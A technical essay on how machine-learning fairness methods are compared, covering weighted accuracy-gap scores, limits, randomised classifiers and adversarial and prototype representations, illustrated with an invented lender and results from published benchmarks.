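Sharma and colleagues give a wider range for two groups. They prove that weights from zero up to the *larger* group's share, 0.6 for the lender, are enough to trace the whole trade-off curve. In their proof, they raise the weight until both cut-offs become trivial, so that the lender refuses everyone in group A and accepts everyone in group B. The signed gap is then −1, so it must have passed zero on the way. But one trivial cut-off is enough, because at a weight of 0.4 the lender accepts everyone in group B, and group A's rate cannot be higher than 100%, so the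 signed gap is already zero or negative. Both ranges are correct. Sharma and colleagues need theirs only as the starting interval for a bisection search, and for the lender the extra width adds at most one step.

Their weight multiplies the signed gap, so a weight above 0.24 moves the lender past parity to rules that favour group B. The score at t uses the absolute gap, which grows again once the signed gap passes zero, so the parity rule still has the highest score however large t becomes.

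### Where the bound fails

A group-blind lender cannot carry out the first step of the proof, because it can't change decisions in one group alone. If its features reveal only the repayment class, narrowing the gap by one point lowers accuracy by at least 0.85 points. The original rule then has the best score up to t = 0.85, more than twice the bound.

The switching point can also be far above 1. Suppose a group-blind lender could foresee who will repay, but its features contained no other information about anyone's group. Accepting all the people who repay and nobody else is 100% accurate and leaves a gap of 0.19. To satisfy parity, this lender would have to give repayers and defaulters the same chance of a loan. Its most accurate option would then be to accept everybody, which is right for 52.4% of applicants. It would lose 47.6 points of accuracy to close 19 points of gap, so accepting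 everybody scores higher only above t = 2.5. At t = 1, perfect foresight scores 0.81 and accepting everybody scores 0.524.

The bound can also fail when training is imperfect. The proof compares all possible rules, whereas a researcher compares only the models that training produced, and the one with the smallest gap may be less accurate than it needs to be. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on the Adult data, raising the training weight from 5 to 50 reduced the gap only from 0.032 to 0.028 and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. The network trained with a weight of 50 would score higher than the other only if t were above about 9, although the bound for these data is 0.325.

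### Comparing models with a constant rule

A constant rule has no gap, so its score equals its accuracy at every t. This makes it a useful check on whether a weight is sensible for the models at hand. Consider two invented models for data like Adult, where refusing everyone is right 75% of the time:

| | Accuracy | Gap | Score at t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.814 | 0.760 | 0.670 | 0.490 |
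| Second model | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.792 | 0.780 | 0.760 | 0.720 |
| Constant rule | 0.75 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

The ranking of the two models reverses at t = 0.05/0.14 = 0.36. From the same measurements, a researcher who reports only t = 0.2 would recommend the first model, and one who reports only t = 0.5 would recommend the second. The reversal point is uncertain. If the true difference between the gaps were 12 points instead of 14, it would be at 0.42, and if the difference were 16 points, it would be at 0.31.

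A model scores higher than the constant rule only while t is below

(accuracy − constant rule's accuracy) ÷ gap

This limit is 0.10/0.18 = 0.56 for the first model and 0.05/0.04 = 1.25 for the second. At t = 1, the first model scores eight points less than the constant rule, which ignores every fact about the applicants, and the second scores only one point more. When t is above 1.25, the constant rule scores higher than both models.

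The results on the real data are similar. Zhao and Gordon's ordinary network, with an accuracy of 84.3% and a gap of 0.189, scores below the constant rule from about t = 0.48. The problem is much less severe in the lending example, where the best constant rule is right for only 52.4% of applicants and the original rule scores higher up to t = 1.44. A model for unbalanced data has a smaller lead in accuracy over the constant rule, so a smaller t is enough to cancel it.

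When a constant rule scores best, the comparison may have left out better models. The first two steps of the proof above use only the positive rates, so they apply to any finished model whose owner is allowed to use the group. Suppose the first model's gap favours men and women are a third of the population. If the owner accepts a further 18% of the women, accuracy falls by at most 0.18/3 = 0.06, even if all of these decisions are wrong. The resulting model has no gap and an accuracy of at least 0.79, so it beats the constant rule at every weight and the second model at t = 1. An owner who is not allowed to use the group can't make this change, and in that case the constant rule may score best because t is too high for any useful model to beat it.

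### A weight or a limit

Instead of using a weight, the lender could set a limit on the gap and choose the most accurate rule within it. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, similarly divide training methods into those that constrain unfairness to a set level and those that penalise it with a weight. In both cases, the level or weight must usually be set before training, so a company whose guidelines become stricter after launch has to retrain its model. A lender choosing among finished models can change the weight or limit and select again without retraining.

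A weight limits how much accuracy the lender gives up to reduce the gap. At t = 0.3, the winner gives up at most 0.3 points of accuracy per point of gap compared with any other candidate, but its gap may still be large. The group-blind lender would keep its original rule at this weight, with its gap of 20 points. A limit caps the gap but not the loss of accuracy, and a limit of zero would lower the same lender's accuracy by 17.1 points. A limit of 0.06 also treats a gap of 0.06 as no worse than a gap of zero, yet rejects a gap of 0.061.

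The rule that scores highest at a given weight t is also the most accurate rule when the limit is set at that rule's own gap, because a more accurate rule with no larger gap would have scored higher. Converting a limit to a weight requires a convex trade-off curve, like the lender's, and the weight is then the steepness of the curve at that limit. For the lender, a limit of 0.15 corresponds to t = 0.08 and a limit of 0.05 to t = 0.24.

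However, a single weight can correspond to many limits. At t = 0.24, every rule on the lender's curve with a gap between 0 and 0.10 has the same score, 0.780, so a lender that wants a gap of 0.05 cannot get it by specifying the weight alone. Menon and Williamson point out that a rule can be optimal for the weight without being optimal for the limit. In their extreme case, predicting the label and predicting the group are the same task, and at a certain weight every possible rule has the same score.

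### Models that no weight selects

Suppose the lender can also choose a fourth model, with an accuracy of 0.788 and a gap of 0.05. The middle rule scores higher than this model at every weight below 0.016/0.05 = 0.32, and the parity rule scores higher at every weight above 0.008/0.05 = 0.16. Since these ranges overlap, the fourth model never has the highest score, whatever the weight.

Under a limit of 0.06 on the gap, though, the fourth model is the best single model, because the original and middle rules exceed the limit and the parity rule is less accurate. The fourth model is also not dominated, since none of the other three is at least as good on both measures. It never gets the best combined score because, on a plot of accuracy against the gap, it lies below the straight line between the parity rule and the middle rule. At a gap of 0.05, that line is at an accuracy of 0.792. With an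 accuracy of 0.793, the fourth model would lie above the line and have the best score for t between 0.22 and 0.26.

Wei and Niethammer show that the same difficulty affects training. Nearly all methods that reduce unfairness during training minimise the error plus a weight times the unfairness, and such a sum can find only those solutions that no straight line between two others passes above. As an alternative they use the *Chebyshev* score, which looks only at a model's worse shortfall. For each model, calculate how far its accuracy falls short of the best, multiply this by a chosen factor, and compare the result with the gap. The model for which the larger of the two numbers is smallest wins. With a factor of 2, the lender's candidates compare as follows:

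| Rule | 2 × accuracy shortfall | Gap | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fourth model | 0.048 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Parity | 0.064 | 0 | 0.064 |

The fourth model has the best score here, and would have it with any factor between about 1.6 and 4.2. Every undominated model scores best under some factor. But the factor is no longer an exchange rate between accuracy and the gap. If the fourth model's accuracy rose from 0.788 to 0.800 at the same gap, its score would still be 0.05. Because such an improvement can leave the Chebyshev score unchanged, a model can tie with one that is plainly worse, so a second criterion is needed to break ties.

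It is less clear how often the models that a weighted sum misses matter in practice. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) constructs a case with three undominated policies and two measures of unfairness, one for the decisions and one for their outcomes. No weighted sum of the two measures selects the middle policy, which can yield the highest value. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) uses networks trained to edit other networks to compare a weighted sum, on the Adult data, with a search method that can also find such models. The two trade-off curves looked similar, though the weighted sum needed more trials to cover its curve. This is one comparison on one dataset, and the curves were measured on new records, where a solution that was optimal in training may no longer be optimal.

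### Filling the holes by randomising

The lender can do better than the fourth model by mixing two rules it already has. For each applicant, it tosses a coin to decide whether to apply the middle rule or the parity rule. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, note that such a mixture's error rate and positive rates for each group are the averages of those of the rules it combines. The lender's mixture therefore has a gap of 0.05, the same as the fourth model, and an accuracy of 0.792, which is 0.004 higher. Under the limit of 0.06, the lender can use the middle rule 60% of the time and reach an accuracy of 0.794. Once mixtures are allowed, the fourth model is never the best choice under either a weight or a limit.

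Mixing two rules with opposite gaps narrows the gap further, because signed gaps cancel. The bisection search for the lender's cut-offs alternated between a rule with a signed gap of +0.10 and an accuracy of 0.804 and a rule with a signed gap of −0.10 and an accuracy of 0.756. An equal mixture of the two has no gap and an accuracy of 0.780, the same as the parity rule.

Agarwal and colleagues construct such mixtures automatically, for any learning algorithm that can weight some mistakes more heavily than others. Their method works like a game between two players. In each round, one player sets penalties for breaking the fairness constraints, and the other trains the classifier that does best under those penalties. If the classifier breaks a constraint, the penalty for breaking it goes up in the next round. The game stops when neither player could gain more than a small preset amount by changing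 strategy. The final classifier uses one of the trained classifiers, picked at random, for each decision.

Randomising helps most when many people have the same features. In an example from *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022), two groups are the same size. Everyone in the first has identical features and a 3/4 chance of a positive label. In the second, half of the people have a 1/2 chance and the other half have no chance. A rule without randomness must accept all of the first group or none of it, so it can satisfy parity only by accepting or refusing everybody, and either choice is right half of the time. A rule that accepts a random half of the first group, and the half of the second with a 1/2 chance, also satisfies parity and is right 5/8 of the time. The most accurate rule is right 3/4 of the time, with a gap of 1/2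 between the groups' acceptance rates. The best parity rule therefore scores higher than the most accurate rule when t is above 0.25 if randomising is allowed, but only when t is above 0.5 if it is not.

Randomising decisions gains much less when probabilities vary almost continuously, because hardly anyone is exactly on a cut-off. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) describes a randomised method whose decisions are nearly deterministic, so its users can take the most probable decision each time. They may lose a little accuracy or slightly exceed the permitted unfairness.

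The most common objection to randomising is that the same person can get different answers on different days. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) adds that people can exploit this by trying repeatedly, since even a random classifier that is right 99% of the time on a given case will probably make a mistake within a few hundred attempts. A rejected borrower with an even chance of a loan needs far fewer attempts. Suppose the lender achieves parity by giving each of group A's 120 applicants at 0.7 an even chance. If everyone it refuses applies once more, three quarters of the 120 end up with a loan, and group A's positive rate rises from 50% to 55%, five points above parity.

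The lender could prevent this by making one draw per person and keeping the result. However, *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* reports that an earlier method for fixing decisions in advance typically gave similar people very different decisions. Another problem, noted in *FIFA* (2022), is that the method of Agarwal and colleagues has to store every classifier in the mixture for use at prediction time, which is hard with large networks. Users of that method may then prefer a grid search over penalties, which ends with one ordinary classifier but can again miss models in the holes.

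Randomness has one advantage for applicants who don't try to game the system. If the chance of a loan rises gradually with the strength of an application, nobody gains much by adjusting a figure to get just over a cut-off. Some arbitrariness is also hard to avoid in the lender's case. Parity at the lowest cost means refusing 60 of 120 people who are equally likely to repay, and unless the lender draws lots, it has to choose between them using something unrelated to repayment.

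## Experiments at one weight and across a range of weights

Researchers use the score at a given weight t to choose among trained models. Zemel and colleagues, who introduced the score, trained a few dozen candidates per dataset and compared them at t = 1. Edwards and Storkey used a different training method, produced many more candidates and compared them at values of t from 0 to 3.

### Prototypes and the score at t = 1

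Zemel and colleagues divide the work between two parties. An impartial party converts each person's record into a new description, called a *representation*, that should hide the protected attribute. A vendor, such as a lender, then builds a classifier from the representations alone.

Their representation consists of a person's resemblance to K prototypes, which are artificial people described by the same features as real ones. If d₁ to d_K are the distances from a person to the prototypes, the person's *membership* in prototype k is

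m_k = exp(−d_k) / (exp(−d₁) + … + exp(−d_K))

A person's memberships add up to 1, and the largest is for the nearest prototype. A person at distances 1 and 2 from two prototypes has memberships of 0.73 and 0.27. If the prototypes' predictions are 0.9 and 0.2, the prediction for the person is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.71.

Training moves the prototypes and changes their predictions to make a loss as small as possible:

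loss = A_z × L_z + A_x × L_x + A_y × L_y

- L_z measures disparity. For each prototype, take the absolute difference between the two groups' average memberships, then add up these differences.
- L_x measures lost information, as the squared error in reconstructing people's features from their memberships.
- L_y measures wrong predictions, and penalises confident mistakes most.

Training also determines how much each feature counts towards the distance, separately for each group, so the rule is group-aware. On the Adult data, "never married" differed most in importance between the sexes, counting for more among women.

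L_z measures differences in the groups' average memberships, and it also limits the gap between their average predictions. Each group's average memberships add up to 1, so the differences between the groups add up to zero, and the positive differences make up half of L_z. Since every prototype's prediction is between 0 and 1, the gap in average predictions is at most half of L_z. On Adult, the largest difference for any prototype was 0.0027. With ten prototypes, the gap could be at most 10 × 0.0027 / 2, or 1.35 percentage points.

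Individual memberships can still reveal a person's group when the averages are equal. Suppose there are two prototypes. Everyone in group A has a membership of one half in each, while half of group B belongs entirely to one prototype and half entirely to the other. The average memberships are one half in both groups, so L_z is zero, but anyone who sees the memberships can tell exactly who is in B. A vendor's yes/no decisions can therefore still have a large gap between the groups.

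In their experiments, Zemel and colleagues kept A_x at 0.01. They tried five values of A_y between 0.1 and 10, and for A_z they tried the same five values and 0, which makes 30 combinations. They compared the prototype method with ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression with a fairness penalty, and four variants of Kamiran and Calders's method, which changes some training labels and then fits a naive Bayes classifier. For each method, they chose one model by the smallest gap on the validation data and another by the highest score at t = 1.

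The experiments used three datasets: German credit, with age as the protected attribute; Adult, with sex as the protected attribute; and Health, which covers 147,473 patients. The Health task was to predict whether a patient would spend any days in hospital in a given year, and the groups were patients over 65 and everyone else.

On all three datasets and under both criteria, the prototype method reached very small gaps and kept fairly high accuracy. The naive Bayes method did well on Adult but was much worse at keeping the gap small on Health. Logistic regression with a penalty limited the gap more consistently but did not match the prototype method overall. The prototype method also gave more consistent predictions to people with similar features.

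The agreement between the two criteria is weaker support than it seems. For models that are allowed to use the group, exact parity gives the best attainable score at t = 1, so choosing by that score tends to favour the same models as choosing by the smallest gap. Neither criterion identifies the best method for a lender that would give up only a tenth of a point of accuracy to reduce the gap by one point. Scoring the 30 prototype models again at t = 0.1 would have shown which method is best for that lender, without training any new models.

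Zemel and colleagues also tested whether a vendor could reuse the representation for another task. They removed age from the Adult records, trained the prototypes as before to predict income and hide sex, and then fitted a linear predictor of age to the memberships. Compared with a linear predictor that used the original features, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the gap between the sexes by more than 97%. The method largely guarantees the smaller gap, because if the sexes have matching average memberships, any linear predictor with moderate coefficients will give them matching average predictions. The accuracy result is more informative because the prototypes were not trained to predict age.

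### An adversary and weights from 0 to 3

Edwards and Storkey replace L_z with a measure that can also detect the leak in the two-prototype example. Their model has four neural networks. An *encoder* converts a person's record into a list of numbers, the representation. From these numbers, a *decoder* reconstructs the record, a *predictor* predicts the label and an *adversary* guesses the group. The loss is

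loss = α × reconstruction error + β × adversary's success + γ × prediction error

Training alternates between adjusting the adversary to guess better and adjusting the other three networks to reduce the loss. The encoder could defeat any adversary by giving everyone the same numbers, but then the decoder and the predictor would get no useful information from them, and the other two terms of the loss would be large.

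The alternation is hard to balance because the encoder gets only a weak signal about how to improve if the adversary is too good, and an uninformative one if the adversary is too poor. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above, say, 90%, and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below, say, 60%, which sometimes improved the results.

The adversary's success limits the gap because the classifier's decision can be used to guess the group. The best possible adversary does at least as well as this guess, provided that it can copy the classifier's rule. If this adversary's balanced error (the average of its error rates in the two groups) is 0.48, the gap is at most 1 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.04. In the experiments, the predictor was a logistic regression and the adversary had one to three hidden layers, so the adversary was flexible enough to imitate the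 predictor.

Edwards and Storkey compared this method with the prototype method on two datasets, Adult and Diabetes. For Adult, the protected attribute was again sex. The Diabetes data contain about 100,000 records from US hospitals, and the task is to predict whether a patient will be readmitted. The protected attribute was race, which they reduced to "Caucasian" and everyone else. They used 80,000 of these records for training and about 10,000 each for validation and testing.

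The comparison took four steps:

1. Split the records at random into training, validation and test data.
2. Train 100 models with each method, drawing the settings at random. For both methods α was 0.05, β came from the range 0 to 50 and γ from the range 0 to 10. The number of layers, units or prototypes was also random.
3. For each t from 0 to 3, choose each method's model with the highest score on the validation data, and calculate its score on the test data.
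4. Subtract one method's test score from the other's.

They repeated this on five random splits, which gave five differences for each t, and calculated a 95% interval for the average difference. Because both methods used the same splits, much of the noise cancelled out of the difference.

The adversarial method had the higher average score at every t on both datasets. The interval excluded zero for most values of t on Adult and up to about t = 2 on Diabetes. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison at t = 1, because the advantage does not depend on one choice of weight.

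The intervals are probably too narrow as a guide to new data. On Adult, each of the five training sets contains 35,000 of the 45,222 records, so any two share about three quarters of their records and the five differences are not independent. The cause of the advantage is also uncertain. Edwards and Storkey found that the prototype method was sensitive to its settings and starting values and often got stuck during training. A flexible neural network may also predict income better than a set of prototypes, with or without an adversary.

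The results were often not very sensitive to t, except at the steps where the choice switches between models. This is expected over most of the range, because once t exceeds a bound, the best group-aware rule always satisfies parity. On Adult the bound is 0.325, so nearly nine tenths of the range from 0 to 3 lies above it. On Diabetes the bound is at most 0.5, so at least five sixths of the range does. If a plot is flat above 1, a user with a t of 0.1 or 0.2 can't assume the results are equally insensitive near that value.

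### Training weights and the weight t

The loss and the score are easy to confuse because both contain weights on accuracy and disparity. The training weights in the loss, such as A_z and β, determine which models a researcher gets, and the weight t in the score determines which of those models the researcher prefers.

Suppose the invented lender's three rules came from networks trained with β at 2, 10 and 40. At t = 0.1 the middle rule has the highest score, so the lender chooses the network trained with β = 10. The lender would still give up only a tenth of a point of accuracy, not ten points, to narrow the gap by one point. The value of t sets that rate, while β = 10 is the training setting that happened to produce the chosen network.

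A training weight does not give the rate at which a model trades accuracy for a smaller gap, because it multiplies smoother substitutes for these quantities, such as the adversary's success, and the substitutes have different scales. In Zemel and colleagues' loss, as printed, L_y adds up errors over everyone in the training data, while L_z cannot exceed 2. Doubling the number of records therefore doubles the influence of prediction errors on training but leaves the influence of parity unchanged. The same A_z would have much less effect on the Health data than on the German data, which covers only a thousand borrowers.

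How a training weight affects the gap also has to be found by experiment. Edwards and Storkey plotted the gap on Adult against β/(β + γ), the relative weight on hiding the group. The gap fell roughly linearly as this weight rose, until further increases had little effect.

The distinction between the two kinds of weight explains why the experiments use random settings. A search method such as Bayesian optimisation chooses new settings based on earlier results. It needs a score to improve, and that score depends on t, so a researcher who wanted results at ten weights would have to run ten searches. Random settings do not depend on earlier results, so the same 100 models can be scored at every t with almost no extra computation, and both methods get the same number of attempts at each weight. Edwards and Storkey recommend a targeted search for users who already know their t.

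Random search can still cover some values of t better than others. With β drawn evenly from 0 to 50 and γ from 0 to 10, β is larger in nine draws out of ten. If a large β mainly produces models with small gaps, few candidates will be good for a low t. The range also affects the comparison between methods, because settings that suit one may not suit the other. The prototype method's reconstruction weight was 0.05 here, five times the value its inventors had used.

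A user can also control an adversarial method with a limit. In *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification* (Celis and Keswani, 2019), the limit is a minimum ratio between the groups' positive rates. During training, the algorithm saves the most accurate version of the classifier so far that meets this minimum. It also removes from each step towards accuracy the part that lies along the direction used for fairness, so that improving accuracy doesn't undo progress on parity. On Adult and on artificial data, this change always gave a higher ratio than ordinary steps did. However, the algorithm checks the ratio on the training records, so the ratio may be lower for new people.

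### Models that users can adjust after training

Covering the whole trade-off curve by training a separate network for each weight takes a lot of computation. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) train a single network that takes the training weight as an extra input. During training, the algorithm repeatedly draws new weights at random, and the network learns to make the predictions that suit each one. A user can then enter a weight and get the corresponding classifier without further training.

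Taufiq and colleagues also put 95% intervals around the curve. Suppose they are 97.5% confident that a model's accuracy is at least 0.83, and 97.5% confident that its gap is at most 0.10. They can then be 95% confident that a gap of 0.10 or less is attainable at an accuracy of 0.83. This upper limit on the smallest attainable gap holds even if the network is badly trained. The lower limit is harder to set, because another model might have a smaller gap at the same accuracy. They estimate how much smaller from separately trained networks, usually two.

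The experiments tested other methods against these intervals on Adult, COMPAS, a set of photographs and a set of online comments. The table shows how often a method's disparity was above the interval for its accuracy, and roughly how long it took to train enough models for a curve. The percentages combine results for the statistical parity gap, equal opportunity and equalised odds.

| Method | Worse than the interval allows | Training time |
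|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% | 67 hours |
| Adjustment of a trained classifier | 35% | 8 hours |
| Penalty based on a log-sigmoid function | 33% | 67 hours |
| Agarwal and colleagues' method | 21% | 60 hours |
| Linear penalty | 14% | 67 hours |
| Penalty based on estimated densities | 3% | 57 hours |
| A separate network for each weight | 2% | 67 hours |
| One network with the weight as input | 0% | under 2 hours |

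The last figure in the middle column is not independent evidence, because Taufiq and colleagues built the intervals from that same network. The 2% for separate networks is more informative and suggests that one network can produce nearly the same curve as 40 in about a fortieth of the time. Training two more networks for the lower limit reduces the speedup to a factor of about 13.

The intervals can also prevent false conclusions. On COMPAS, Taufiq and colleagues evaluated one model on two different test sets. For accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66, one curve had clearly larger gaps than the other. Both curves lay within the intervals, but without them, an analyst who did not know that the curves came from the same model might have concluded that one method was inferior.

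FairBayes adjusts each group's cut-off after training. Sakata and Fukuchi change the training so that this adjustment gives better results. Their method is based on how much accuracy a lender recovers when it relaxes parity. When the invented lender raises its limit on the gap from 0 to 0.10, it recovers 2.4 points of accuracy by accepting 60 more applicants from group A whose probability is 0.7. Each changed decision recovers more accuracy the further the applicant's probability is from one half. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train the model to move probabilities between one half and the parity cut-off closer to that cut-off, while keeping the predictions accurate.

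They compared whole curves by their *hypervolume*, the area of the accuracy-gap plot made up of points that at least one of a method's models beats on both measures, so a larger hypervolume is better. For the three adjustable methods, they trained one model per run and evaluated it at ten settings. The last column gives the better result from two methods that need a new model for each setting. All figures are averages over five runs.

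| Data | One network with the weight as input | FairBayes | Sakata and Fukuchi | Best method that needs retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs) | 0.607 | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.773 |
| UTKFace (photographs) | 0.748 | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.649 | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.644 | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.841 |

The new method had the largest area among the adjustable ones on every dataset. On Adult it led FairBayes by only 0.016, and each method's standard deviation between runs was about 0.04. The clearest improvement was on CelebA, where the lead was 0.094 and the standard deviations were 0.005 and 0.026. The methods that need retraining had larger areas on UTKFace and COMPAS, but they produced some poor models. Sakata and Fukuchi's method scored best on all four datasets under a second measure, which penalises such models.

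The single network that takes the weight as an input ranked last by hypervolume on every dataset, although Taufiq and colleagues had found it about as good as separate networks. Its size may explain the result, since Sakata and Fukuchi cite earlier evidence that such a network must be about twice as wide as an ordinary one to do equally well at every weight. These conflicting findings are a reason to test an adjustable model at the weights a user cares about before relying on it.

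### Benchmarks that compare whole curves

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six datasets. Their main experiments used five tasks from US census data, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, and compared four racial groups. For each task, they trained 50 models with each of 20 algorithms, again with random settings. They measured disparity by equalised odds, so the results are only indirect evidence about statistical parity.

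They identify two common errors in earlier comparisons. Researchers often compared a method that removes disparity completely with one that removes only part of it, which is easier. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could look better at achieving fairness just because its model predicted more accurately.

Cruz and Hardt introduced *unprocessing* to separate the two. They kept the scores of a model trained for fairness and chose new cut-offs for each group to maximise accuracy alone. The resulting accuracy shows how well the scores predict the label without the fairness requirement. They then adjusted the cut-offs of the model whose scores gave the highest accuracy on the validation data to meet successively stricter limits on disparity.

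On every dataset, this one model with adjusted cut-offs matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity, within 95% bootstrap intervals. On three of the five census tasks, the best scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. The method helped by improving the predictions, and the new cut-offs then reduced the disparity. The prototype method could reach low disparity, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

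The theory of group-specific cut-offs suggests a similar result for statistical parity if the scores are close to the true probabilities and the rule may use the group. Wilms and Heitz found the same pattern on Adult, where cut-offs on a simple logistic regression beat a more elaborate training method. A comparison between two adversarial or prototype methods should therefore also include adjusted cut-offs on the best ordinary model. Edwards and Storkey's experiment did not include these, so it shows that their method beat the prototypes, but not that an adversary was necessary.

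The newest benchmark tests a different kind of model, the *tabular foundation model*, which is trained once on many tables. It then makes predictions for a new table from labelled examples that the user supplies, without any further training. A bank that uses such a model therefore has no training step in which to add a fairness penalty. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) add the penalty to the original training instead. They generate artificial tables, pick one column of each at random as the protected attribute, and train the model against an adversary that guesses this column, much as Edwards and Storkey did. When the bank later uses the model, it marks the protected attribute in its labelled examples but does not have to supply it for the people it is deciding about.

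Versions of the model with training weights of 0.1, 0.7, 10 and 25 were tested on 120 census tasks, combining five prediction problems, three protected attributes and eight states. Compared with the strongest ordinary foundation model, disparity fell by 32% to 75% across three measures (the gap, equal opportunity and equalised odds), and accuracy fell by 2% to 11%. With a training weight of 0.7, the model was more accurate than logistic regression and had less disparity. Results on 12 further tasks from six other datasets led to the same conclusions.

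Kenfack and colleagues also compared their models' predictions of income in Alabama with those of classifiers trained by Agarwal and colleagues' method at limits from 0.01 to 1.0. Neither approach was better throughout. When age was the protected attribute, Agarwal and colleagues' method had better trade-offs for equal opportunity and equalised odds. In another test, Kenfack and colleagues used the foundation model only to produce representations and trained a standard classifier on them. When sex was the protected attribute, this gave a better curve than Zemel and colleagues' prototypes.

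Averaged over the tasks, the curve of accuracy against disparity was nearly a straight line. If that also held for a single task, the score at t would almost never select a model from the middle of the curve. It would select the most accurate model at weights below the line's slope and the model with the smallest gap at weights above it. A user who wanted a model in between would need a limit. The published curves also include versions saved at different points in training, and choosing the best of these in practice would require validation data. The ranges of 32% to 75% and 2% to 11% avoid this problem because they describe only the final version at each training weight.

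### What a sound comparison reports

A comparison between methods can look different depending on the range and spacing of the t values tested. Suppose one method finds the invented lender's three group-aware rules. Another method, which is not allowed to use the group, finds only the original rule and the best group-blind parity rule, which has an accuracy of 0.641. The table gives each method's best score, with the best constant rule for comparison.

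| t | Group-aware method | Group-blind method | Difference | Accept everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0 | 0.524 |
| 0.1 | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.002 | 0.524 |
| 0.2 | 0.784 | 0.772 | 0.012 | 0.524 |
| 0.5 | 0.780 | 0.712 | 0.068 | 0.524 |
| 1 | 0.780 | 0.641 | 0.139 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.780 | 0.641 | 0.139 | 0.524 |

At t = 0.1 the methods are almost equal, and at t = 1 they are 14 points apart. A researcher who used steps of 0.1 from 0 to 3 would test 31 weights. Of these, 22 would repeat the comparison in the last two rows, and only three would be below 0.24, the weight at which the group-aware method's choice changes. An average over all 31 would mostly reflect high values of t. It is better to give the switching points or to space the weights more closely near zero. For two groups and models that may use the group, there is little reason to go far beyond the smaller group's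 share. For other models, the range should continue until the winner stops changing.

Every such table should include the constant rule. It scores far lower than the others in this example, but on data like Adult it can outscore useful models at a t below 1. The table should also report accuracy and both groups' positive rates alongside the score, so that readers can calculate the score at any other t.

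Each difference also needs an interval, because noise in the gap has a larger effect as t rises. Taufiq and colleagues' intervals hold at one chosen point of the curve. A claim about the whole curve, such as "this method is better at every weight", needs wider intervals that hold at all points simultaneously. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) derive such bounds in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* for a single model that serves several groups.

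Researchers should fix t, or the whole range of t, before they look at the test results. At t = 0 a comparison depends only on accuracy, and at a high t it depends almost entirely on the gap. If two methods are equally good and the errors in the two measures are independent, testing at the 5% level at both ends gives a nearly 10% chance (1 − 0.95²) of finding at least one "significant" difference. A researcher who then reports only the weight with the significant result is reporting a difference that does not exist.

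The choice of models must not depend on the test data either. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025), a paper on adjusting the outputs of large language models, describes a suitable procedure for whole curves. For each random seed, the researchers use the validation data to find the classifiers that no other beats on both accuracy and disparity. They then draw the curve on the test data with exactly these classifiers, in the same order, and average over the seeds. Any that turn out to be worse than others on the test data stay in the curve, because a user choosing from the validation results would have picked them too.

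## Who sets the weight or the limit, and on what grounds

Good records can show how much accuracy the lender loses at each size of gap. How much it ought to lose depends on how much the interests of different applicants should count, which can't be read from the records. Managers, regulators, legislators or judges have to decide that, and it helps them to see what the numbers mean for people.

A lender with a weight of t will make up to 10t more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants for each point it takes off the gap. The table gives the expected errors under the lender's three rules. (The middle rule adds group B's 40 applicants at 0.4, and the parity rule also drops 60 of group A's at 0.7.)

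| Wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants | Original | Middle | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: accepted but default | 60 | 60 | 42 |
| Group A: refused but would have repaid | 60 | 60 | 102 |
| Group B: accepted but default | 32 | 56 | 56 |
| Group B: refused but would have repaid | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| All | 188 | 196 | 220 |

Under the middle rule, 16 more people in group B get a loan and repay it, but 24 more get one and default. Moving from that rule to parity denies 42 people in group A a loan they would have repaid and spares 18 others a default. A default harms both the lender and the borrower. When the lender refuses a good borrower, it loses some interest, while the applicant may lose the chance to buy a car or a home. Accuracy adds all these errors together, so two rules with the same accuracy can harm different people.

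### When one mistake costs more than the other

Accuracy also counts a default and a missed customer as equally bad. Wilms and Heitz let the decision-maker value them differently. If a repaid loan earns G and a default loses L, lending is profitable on average when the repayment probability exceeds L/(L + G). In their simulated example, a default loses half of what a repaid loan earns, so the cut-off is one third. With that cut-off, the invented lender would accept the class with a repayment probability of 0.4 in both groups, and its gap would be 30 points.

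Suppose instead that a repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses four, which puts the cut-off at 0.8.

| Rule | Positive rates, A and B | Accuracy | Profit in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 60% and 40% | 0.812 | 60 |
| Most accurate under parity | 50% and 50% | 0.780 | 10 |
| Most profitable | 40% and 20% | 0.732 | 160 |
| Most profitable under parity | 40% and 40% | 0.764 | 120 |

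Moving from the most profitable rule to the best parity rule costs this lender a quarter of its profit but raises its accuracy by 3.2 points. Choosing the most accurate parity rule instead would cost it nearly all of its profit. A weight on accuracy is therefore a poor guide for a lender with unequal losses. Such a lender should state how much profit a smaller gap is worth, though profit leaves out what borrowers gain and lose.

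### Four ways to choose

The lender could state an exchange rate, set a limit on the gap, or fix a tolerated loss of accuracy and make the gap as small as that allows. Each of these settings leads to a different rule:

| Method | Setting | Gap | Extra wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
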